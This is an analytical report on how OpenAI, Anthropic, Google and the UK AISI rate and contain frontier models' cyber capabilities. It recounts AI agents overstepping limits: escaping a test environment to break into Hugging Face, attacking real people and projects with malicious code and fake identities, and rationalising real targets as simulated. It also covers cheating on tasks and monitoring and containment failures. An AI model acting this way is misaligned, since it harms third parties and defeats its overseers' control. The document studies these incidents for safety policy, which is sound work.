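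On a strict reading, the incident did not meet the first criterion for Critical, since two companies' products are not "many" systems. The second criterion, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets, fits much better, and OpenAI's descriptions support most of it. In July, the company wrote that the incident showed models exploiting "novel attack paths in real-world systems", and in August, that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI may not have meant "hardened" in the framework's sense, but the framework doesn't define the word, so outsiders have no better guide to its meaning than OpenAI's use of it.

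The same reasoning does not apply to Sol. Repeating an exploit that another agent has developed is far easier than devising one, and OpenAI did not report that Sol had found the way into Hugging Face. The incident is compatible with Sol's failure on VulnLMP, which also used different targets.

### Refusals, numbers and weak containment

OpenAI's framework calls for testing models with reduced refusals, so the fact that OpenAI had reduced them here doesn't justify a lower tier. The missing safeguards do matter when judging the danger to the public. OpenAI said the systems protecting its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.

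A better objection is that hundreds of agents acted together. OpenAI wrote that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". The threshold describes what a model can do, and a successful attack by 700 agents does not show that one agent could have managed it. Still, an attacker with access to the model could also run hundreds of copies. OpenAI also found that the unreleased model had learned during training to cooperate through improvised channels, so its skill at teamwork was partly its own. It would be odd to leave that skill out of an assessment of the model's capabilities, especially since OpenAI had set out to train it.

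Others saw the episode mainly as a failure by OpenAI. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, published in Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She thought OpenAI's account also served as an advertisement for its models' power, and warned that it would push lawmakers towards remedies such as a kill switch. In her view, the evidence instead called for compulsory incident reports, independent audits of test environments and liability for harm to third parties. She also cited the security expert Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

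Much in OpenAI's later report supports her. Staff had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company said the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" and also blamed the model's misalignment and OpenAI's weak infrastructure.

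But weak containment explains only part of what happened. The agents got out through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, then broke into a company whose security OpenAI did not run. Better containment would probably have prevented the attack, but the tier is about the model's ability to carry one out, which containment does not change.

### No published tier for the unreleased model

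OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. On 28 July, it promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. Its 37-page technical report mentions the framework but gives no tier for the unreleased model. The accompanying post says only that "Astra-class models", a different group, may have "cyber-critical capabilities". OpenAI does not appear to have published a tier for the model since.

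The company took steps much like those a Critical rating would have required. It reported that it had locked down the model's parameters by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. Wider pauses and new rules followed in August. These steps came too late to serve the tier's main purpose, which is to ensure safeguards are in place before a model can cause harm.

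OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out how capable the unreleased model was, so it could not have waited for a final tier before starting the test. A developer in that position has to contain the model as if it might belong in the highest tier. OpenAI instead used an environment that agents had already broken out of in May and June.

A higher tier might have made less difference for Sol than the duties OpenAI already had under High, which include safeguards against a model acting harmfully on its own during large-scale internal use. The framework does not make clear whether a large evaluation counts as internal use. If it does, OpenAI had a duty to guard against this kind of conduct whether or not Sol belonged in the Critical tier.

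### Unsanctioned actions in outside tests

Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of a cyber test that summer. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, with seven models, in which agents had to attack simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

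Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Sol took the other two, both in one run. OpenAI (2026) reported that Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and tried but failed to make a server containing attack code reachable from the internet.

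According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. A gap that large would be unlikely if the models were equally prone to misbehave and the runs were independent. But some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind, so one bad run could lead to others. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they couldn't solve them within the rules, though that doesn't explain every case of misbehavior.

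In Irregular's simpler incident, a configuration mistake left its models connected to the internet, and a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then used credentials it found to operate the site.

Anthropic found four similar incidents involving its own models, all in tests built by one unnamed partner. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

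Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too generous. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answers to direct questions indicated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers advised testers to count such conduct as evidence of misalignment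 even when the model's stated reason is that nothing is real. That advice is sound, since a model that can rationalise treating any target as simulated could do the same outside a test.

### Capability and inclination

These incidents are much better evidence of what the models are inclined to do than of what they can do. Mythos 5's attempt on the open-source project failed. The break-in at Irregular exploited only a basic flaw, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude had relied on simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Such attacks would not put a model in a higher tier, however alarming it is that the model made them. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of capability because the agents' zero-day exploits worked against real defences.

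A more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to take harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is the successor to Mythos 5, so its lower rate is probably not due to a lack of skill. Anthropic warns that rates in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

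A model's inclinations also depend heavily on how its developer sets it up. After the break-in, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. Those changes affect what a model tries to do but leave its skills largely intact.

That inclination hardly matters when someone sets out to misuse a model, because the attacker supplies the goal. A tier based on ability is therefore a sensible way to decide what safeguards a developer needs against attackers, but it is a poor guide to the risk inside the developer's own test environment, where Sol's 12% cheating rate was a more useful warning than its VulnLMP score.

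## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber: rated Critical, with a more limited outside finding

On 1 September 2026, less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its first model in that tier. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI released it to the public on 3 September. Irregular, the private testing company, found Astra far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Critical tier, which requires success against hardened targets. In December, the UK's AISI supported OpenAI's rating with a different kind of evidence.

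### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

After only a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI announced this the next day, before it had finished its benchmarks. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The delay therefore seems to have been OpenAI's own idea, unlike the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

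By 1 September, OpenAI had changed its wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets", claiming to have demonstrated Critical cyber capability. It never made that change for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High only as a precaution.

A model qualifies as Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits in many hardened systems (the exploit criterion) or carry out a novel attack from start to finish (the attack criterion). OpenAI's explanation of the rating was close to the exploit criterion. It said Astra could find unknown flaws and develop ways to use them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is looser than the framework's "without human intervention", and it omits the framework's phrase "all severity levels".

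### What the benchmarks could show

OpenAI changed most of its tests for Astra. It dropped the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench because models were scoring too close to the maximum. It also dropped VulnLMP, the only test with a threshold for Critical when OpenAI assessed Sol, so nobody can compare the two models on the test that kept Sol out of that tier. OpenAI did not say what score on the new benchmarks would mark Critical, so the results can show a large improvement but not that Astra reached the Critical threshold.

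Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It has five attempts, and an automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A single attempt that reaches the last of these earns full marks for that flaw.

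OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, which dated from 2023, then recalled a different V8 flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to take control. Recalling published flaws would help an attacker exploit software that nobody has updated, but not find zero-days, which the exploit criterion is about. The episode also exposed a gap in the scoring, because the grader checked what an exploit achieved but not which flaw it used.

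OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training cutoff. Noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version, and treats the drop from 100% as a measure of how little the old test still meant. Contamination probably explains part of the drop. But newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI described the new results as rates of full code execution, whereas the old test gives credit for partial progress. The comparison with Sol is more informative. On flaws that neither model should have been able to memorise, Astra succeeded much more often and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

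ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its models escaped in July, has 869 known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and gets no partial credit. A second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, which closes the gap in ExploitBench. OpenAI used an updated version that keeps the test offline and doesn't let models install software packages. Astra solved 42.4%, according to noze, and did better than Sol with fewer tokens.

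Two other tests support the same conclusion. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The 262 challenges come from 19 privately written programs, so a model is unlikely to have seen them before. With four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets that resemble software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets, including one of the three proxies that control outbound internet traffic, and Sol broke one. OpenAI does not rely on any of these components as its only barrier.

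### The attacks under expert supervision

OpenAI's best evidence came from tests in its own laboratory, where Astra attacked real products. Experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and a few common research tools. They could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or help the model out of dead ends, as security researchers normally do when they work with an AI. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that take on parts of the work).

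One target was a browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a prepared HTML file. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it did so after another 12 hours.

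The other target was the kernel of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, which a browser exploit of the kind Astra built could provide.

These results go well beyond what OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 and Sol, neither of which completed an exploit in VulnLMP. Some of the difference may be due to the set-up, because OpenAI did not report giving Sol the same targets and 64 subagents. But the set-up probably does not explain most of it, since Astra also did much better than Sol on the benchmarks.

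The experts' request to adapt the browser attack was a small human contribution that hardly weakens the result, because an attacker would have named the official release from the start. A bigger problem is that outsiders have to accept OpenAI's word that the targets were hardened, since OpenAI reasonably withheld the names and configurations of both products while their makers fixed the flaws. The rating delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, which is some reason to believe it, but a dramatic hacking result is also good publicity for a company that sells security tools.

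### What Irregular measured

Irregular works closely with OpenAI, which in August called it "one of our external cybersecurity testing partners". In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular describes the evaluation as joint work and thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. It is hard to say which way this relationship would bias the result, because OpenAI had reasons to want both a credible Critical rating and reassurance about the release.

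Irregular compared Astra and Sol on three sets of tests:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierCyber, all challenges solved** | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| **FrontierCyber, Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **FrontierCyber, Medium** | 15% | 30% |
| **FrontierCyber, Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **FrontierCyber, Elite** | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| **CyScenarioBench, average success** | 27% | 59% |
| **Short challenges: network attacks** | 94% | 100% |
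| **Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws** | 85% | 100% |
| **Short challenges: evasion** | 51% | 52% |

On FrontierCyber, the closest of these to OpenAI's exploit criterion, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. OpenAI reported that each Astra success cost roughly a third as much as a Sol success, at the same price per token.

FrontierCyber percentages depend heavily on which challenges Irregular includes. When OpenAI released Sol in July, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, in Irregular's test. Sol solved 15% on the version of FrontierCyber used for Astra. Irregular ran both models on that version, so the comparison between them is fair, but scores from different months are hard to compare.

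Three of Astra's zero-days illustrate what a success involved. Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker on the network run commands with the database's privileges, even on the latest release. It exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code. It also found that, on an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

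OpenAI's summary of the browser result leaves out that Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. The exploit would therefore not have been enough to take over a browser with normal settings. OpenAI's own test did include a sandbox escape.

Astra scored 52% on evasion, about the same as Sol's 51% and the 53% that Irregular measured in February for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Thinking. The challenges may have changed since then, but these scores don't show newer models getting better at staying hidden. That lack of improvement could matter a great deal against a target with a security team.

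Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It did not say whether Astra belonged in the Critical tier.

### Why Irregular found less than OpenAI

OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", which neither defined. Irregular also did not say how many of its targets were "fully hardened". If "fully" sets a higher bar than the framework does, both findings could be correct, because Astra could defeat ordinary strong defences and still fail against the best. But an official browser release with its sandbox running is about as well defended as consumer software gets, and many readers would call it fully hardened. If Irregular would too, OpenAI drew a capability out of Astra that Irregular did not.

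Differences in elicitation could explain that. OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day on one browser, with web access, source code and dozens of subagents. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. For some targets Astra also lacked convenient source code, and on the phone it had to reconstruct how the software worked. Irregular did not publish how much time or computing power it allowed for each challenge, but with 226 challenges, it probably did not match OpenAI's effort on every one.

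OpenAI could also choose its targets. It wrote that it had tested Astra on hardened software "including" a browser and a kernel, but described only those two. If Astra failed on other targets, its success rate would be closer to the one Irregular found.

The seven Elite challenges are also too few to show that Astra can't solve such problems. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 0.05). A score of 0 out of 7 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, at the one-sided 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the seven challenges as a random sample of very hard targets, which they are not.

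Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. If they were no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, of which it solved 39%, it would still fail all seven about 3% of the time. If they were like the Medium ones, of which it solved 30%, it would do so about 8% of the time. The Elite challenges are therefore probably harder for Astra than the rest, as Irregular intended, but it may still be able to solve some of them. Irregular's labels are predictions of difficulty, and they were not very accurate below Elite. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones.

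OpenAI's and Irregular's results probably differ mainly because the two elicited Astra's capabilities differently and tested it on different targets. Irregular's finding is useful evidence that Astra doesn't reliably break the strongest defences. It is only weak evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra broke two strong ones, because failures on other targets don't show that those two exploits failed.

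### Whether two targets are "many"

The exploit criterion requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described complete attacks on two, a browser and a kernel, which is not "many" in ordinary English. Both are unusually important because a flaw in either can expose a very large number of machines, but the criterion is based on the number of systems, not the number of machines running them.

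OpenAI's argument is stronger if the other zero-days count as well. Astra also broke into a database and a phone in Irregular's tests, and it broke ten targets in Sandbox Bench, most of them with zero-days. These cover a fair number of different products, but they are easier targets. Some of the Sandbox Bench software relies on further layers of protection around it, and a bug in how a phone handles text messages falls far short of control of a critical system.

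The evidence for "all severity levels" is better, because the flaws Astra found ranged from the text-message bug to the full takeover of a computer through its browser. Overall, it is plausible that Astra meets the exploit criterion, but this is not proven on a strict reading. OpenAI was still right to apply the Critical rating. A developer that waited for its model to exploit a third or fourth hardened product could rate the model more precisely, but would not have its safeguards ready in time.

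### AISI's evidence for the attack criterion

OpenAI published much less evidence about complete attacks. Astra's 59% on CyScenarioBench was relevant, but that test's scenarios are simulated. Stronger evidence came on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor that OpenAI launched in November.

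Zero Energy simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for models to find, but this time they left none, so models had to find their own way through. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

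| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed runs that succeeded** | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| **Median time to succeed** | — | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| **Median cost** | — | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The headline figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 are for GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. AISI thought Sol might have done better with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

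According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI saw both Astra models go beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. This is almost exactly OpenAI's attack criterion, and AISI said its results supported the Critical rating.

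The main weakness of the test is that the network had automated security controls but no team to notice an intruder and respond, so AISI could not say whether the models would avoid detection in a real company. AISI in effect decided that a network can be hardened without such a team, which is a defensible reading of an undefined word. But given Astra's poor evasion scores, the result might have been quite different with defenders present.

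AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what they did. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

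The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they can beat Zero Energy. This is weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same one. FrontierCyber offers more variety, with 226 different challenges. Neither test alone shows how often Astra would succeed against well-defended organisations in general, but AISI's result makes it much harder to argue that Irregular's result of zero should have kept Astra from being rated Critical.

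### How OpenAI could release a Critical model

Under the framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same condition that applies to a High model. OpenAI judged on 1 September that Astra met this condition, and also wrote then that its own testers were still carrying out a new wave of attacks on the safeguards.

OpenAI said that the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets, the two abilities that define Critical. As Anthropic had done with Claude Fable 5, OpenAI based the public release on what users could get from the product rather than on what the underlying model could do.

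The published evidence for this is encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once, so refusals alone are not enough to support the claim. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including classifiers and tighter limits for accounts that look risky.

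OpenAI also had to guard against Astra misbehaving on its own. It added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Monitors in the released product check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

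Far fewer users had access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities than to the model itself. OpenAI first gave that access to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, though OpenAI would not name the companies. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) could therefore describe Astra as both OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model and under new restrictions.

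### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI interrupted its work several times between July and October. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards it gets:

| When | What stopped | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **After the Hugging Face break-in** | Research runs in which the most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
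| **Two weeks, over by 18 August** | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Stronger security and monitoring in the research environment |
| **From 7 August** | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls | A possible Critical rating |
| **Until 28 August** | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment and new security requirements |
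| **20 September to 1 October** | Training and testing of the most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

It is hard to tell how much of this the tier caused. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. But a spokesperson later told the magazine that Astra was late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI also dated the two-week pause from the break-in.

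The 7 August measures are the clearest effect of the tier, since OpenAI announced them together with the finding that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first. The break-in might have led to similar measures without any framework, but the framework gave staff a reason to apply them to a model that had not yet done anything wrong.

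The pause in September is more troubling because a research model reached the internet after OpenAI had declared its safeguards good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described a move to training environments with no internet connection. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding such flaws through deliberate testing is much better than finding them by accident, but the results suggest that OpenAI's earlier confidence in containment was premature.

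### From tiers to safety cases

When OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, it was also changing how it trains models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was introducing security and alignment measures earlier and applying stronger safeguards when it scaled up the later stages of training.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the safety cases it had introduced, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

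That speed helps only after someone has decided to give the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, a model could keep working for an hour before anyone stopped it. That would have been a major improvement during the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be too slow for a model that works several times faster.

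A safety case can address conduct that a cyber tier doesn't cover. For instance, OpenAI would have to explain why a model that cheats as often as Sol is still safe to run in a given environment. But a safety case is harder to check than compliance with a written rule. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of skipping a safeguard in February because a table listed it. A watchdog would find it much harder to show that an argument was inadequate, especially if OpenAI doesn't publish it in full.

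### GPT-6 Cyber and the two levels of Daybreak

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals that it also rated Critical. OpenAI gave far fewer people access to it than to Astra. Both models are part of Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber work, which has two levels. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security research.

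| | Who can use it | Cyber work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Astra, standard version** | The general public | Ordinary security questions, with blocks on high-risk help |
| **Astra through Daybreak Blue** | Approved organisations and researchers, in a growing early test | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents |
| **GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red** | At first, selected customers among those approved for Red | Advanced research on flaws, building exploits, simulating attacks |

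OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). The company trains its Cyber models to be more skilled and to refuse less often when a task could help either attackers or defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained this model to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which became an obvious concern after July.

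OpenAI's researchers used the model on two open-source products that experts have examined for years. They found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. In the Linux kernel, they built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. In a similar study in July, Sol produced exploits for less than a fifth as many flaws.

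These numbers are extraordinary for software of this quality, but they don't settle the questions about the Critical rating. The exploit criterion requires exploits across many systems, and all 948 Linux flaws are in one system. Researchers were using the model, so the totals don't show what it would do without human intervention. The count also depends on how many copies of the model OpenAI ran and for how long. Because the earlier study used Sol, the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-6 Cyber adds to Astra.

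Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating, so the rating can't determine who may use them. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber because the model refuses less and is better at attacks, and the framework has no tier above Critical to express that difference. The problem will grow if most new models reach the top tier. OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical on 17 November, 11 weeks after it first used the label. As Thesis9 reported, OpenAI again released a restricted version to the public and reserved a more permissive one for approved security users in Daybreak.

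## Google's Gemini models: a warning line below the threshold

Google has one formal threshold for cyber risk and a lower line meant to warn the company before a model reaches that threshold. Four models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, crossed the warning line, but Google judged that none had reached the threshold. Gemini 4 followed in autumn 2026, and Google gave it to vetted defenders first.

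### One threshold, based on harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. A CCL marks the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It does not correspond to OpenAI's Critical tier, despite the similar name. The only cyber CCL is "Cyber uplift level 1", where uplift means the help a model gives an attacker. A model reaches this level if it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

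Google's threshold describes consequences, whereas OpenAI's High threshold describes tasks that a model can do. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model that raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2% would add $1 billion a year in expected harm, even if no attack occurred. Google's threshold gives no number for deciding whether this is "severe scale". The estimate would also depend on how many attackers want to use the model and how quickly defenders adapt, which no hacking test measures.

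Google says in a footnote that it measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. A new Gemini model can therefore reach the CCL even if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help. Google can consider rival models later, when it decides whether to release its own. The framework says that releasing another model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

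### What the warning line triggers

Google calls the lower line an alert threshold. It should flag that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. Google can base the threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other information.

| | Alert threshold | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysis** | Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL | Google assesses the remaining risk and backs this with a safety case |
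| **Safeguards** | A response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards | Enough safeguards to make the remaining risk of an outside release acceptable |
| **Security of the model's parameters** | No set level | "Security level 2+" recommended, which covers insiders and well-resourced criminal groups |

The duties at the CCL are looser than those at OpenAI's Critical tier. Google requires the safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other developers apply to similar models. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google makes the decision, but the framework's governance section doesn't name it.

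Google's duties at the alert threshold are even looser. Google's response plan may consist of "updating the alert threshold" if the company finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL.

### How the framework changed

This section describes version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from April 2026 and appears to be the latest. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, version 2 in February 2025 and version 3 that September. However, Google's report on Gemini 4 has a chapter on "Loss of Control", a heading that version 3.1 does not use, so the company may have revised the framework since.

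Google's framework has included the warning line since its first version in 2024. At that time, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning, and to set the line low enough to cover the gap between tests. Version 3.1 of the framework has no such timetable. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it if a later version is so much more capable that the earlier conclusion might no longer hold. The warning is harder to interpret without a fixed schedule, because a margin large enough for three months between tests may be too small for nine months.

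Version 3 changed the threshold itself. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Google had previously also tested for a second cyber level, for autonomous attacks, but its reports under version 3 assess only uplift. Version 3.1 then added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. Cyber has no tracked level, so the alert threshold is the only formal marker below the CCL.

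### Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the cyber alert. It also had the worst gap between launch and disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released it in late March without a safety report, which critics said broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 for both cyber levels, autonomy and uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three sets of capture-the-flag tasks, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, used mainly to test autonomy. Google tested uplift with a "key skills" benchmark covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. The model reached neither level but crossed the alert threshold for uplift.

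By November 2025, Google had dropped the capture-the-flag tasks because they added little to the key skills benchmark. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also explains how the company relates test scores to harm. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms, and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

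This method explains how a model can do very well on hard exercises and still fall short of the CCL. If writing the exploit accounts for 20% of an attack's cost, a model that does it for nothing makes the whole attack only 20% cheaper. To make the attack ten times cheaper, it would have to remove 90% of the cost, which means helping with nearly every phase. (These percentages are illustrations, not Google's estimates.)

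Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the benchmark, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. It did not solve any of the second version's 13 challenges from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL, and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

The first set of challenges was nearly too easy to measure the model's ability and the second was too hard, so the two scores show little about where between them its ability lay. The model failed all 13 of the harder challenges, but if they are a fair sample of such tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 21%. An attacker who can choose among many targets could do a lot of damage with a success rate well below that.

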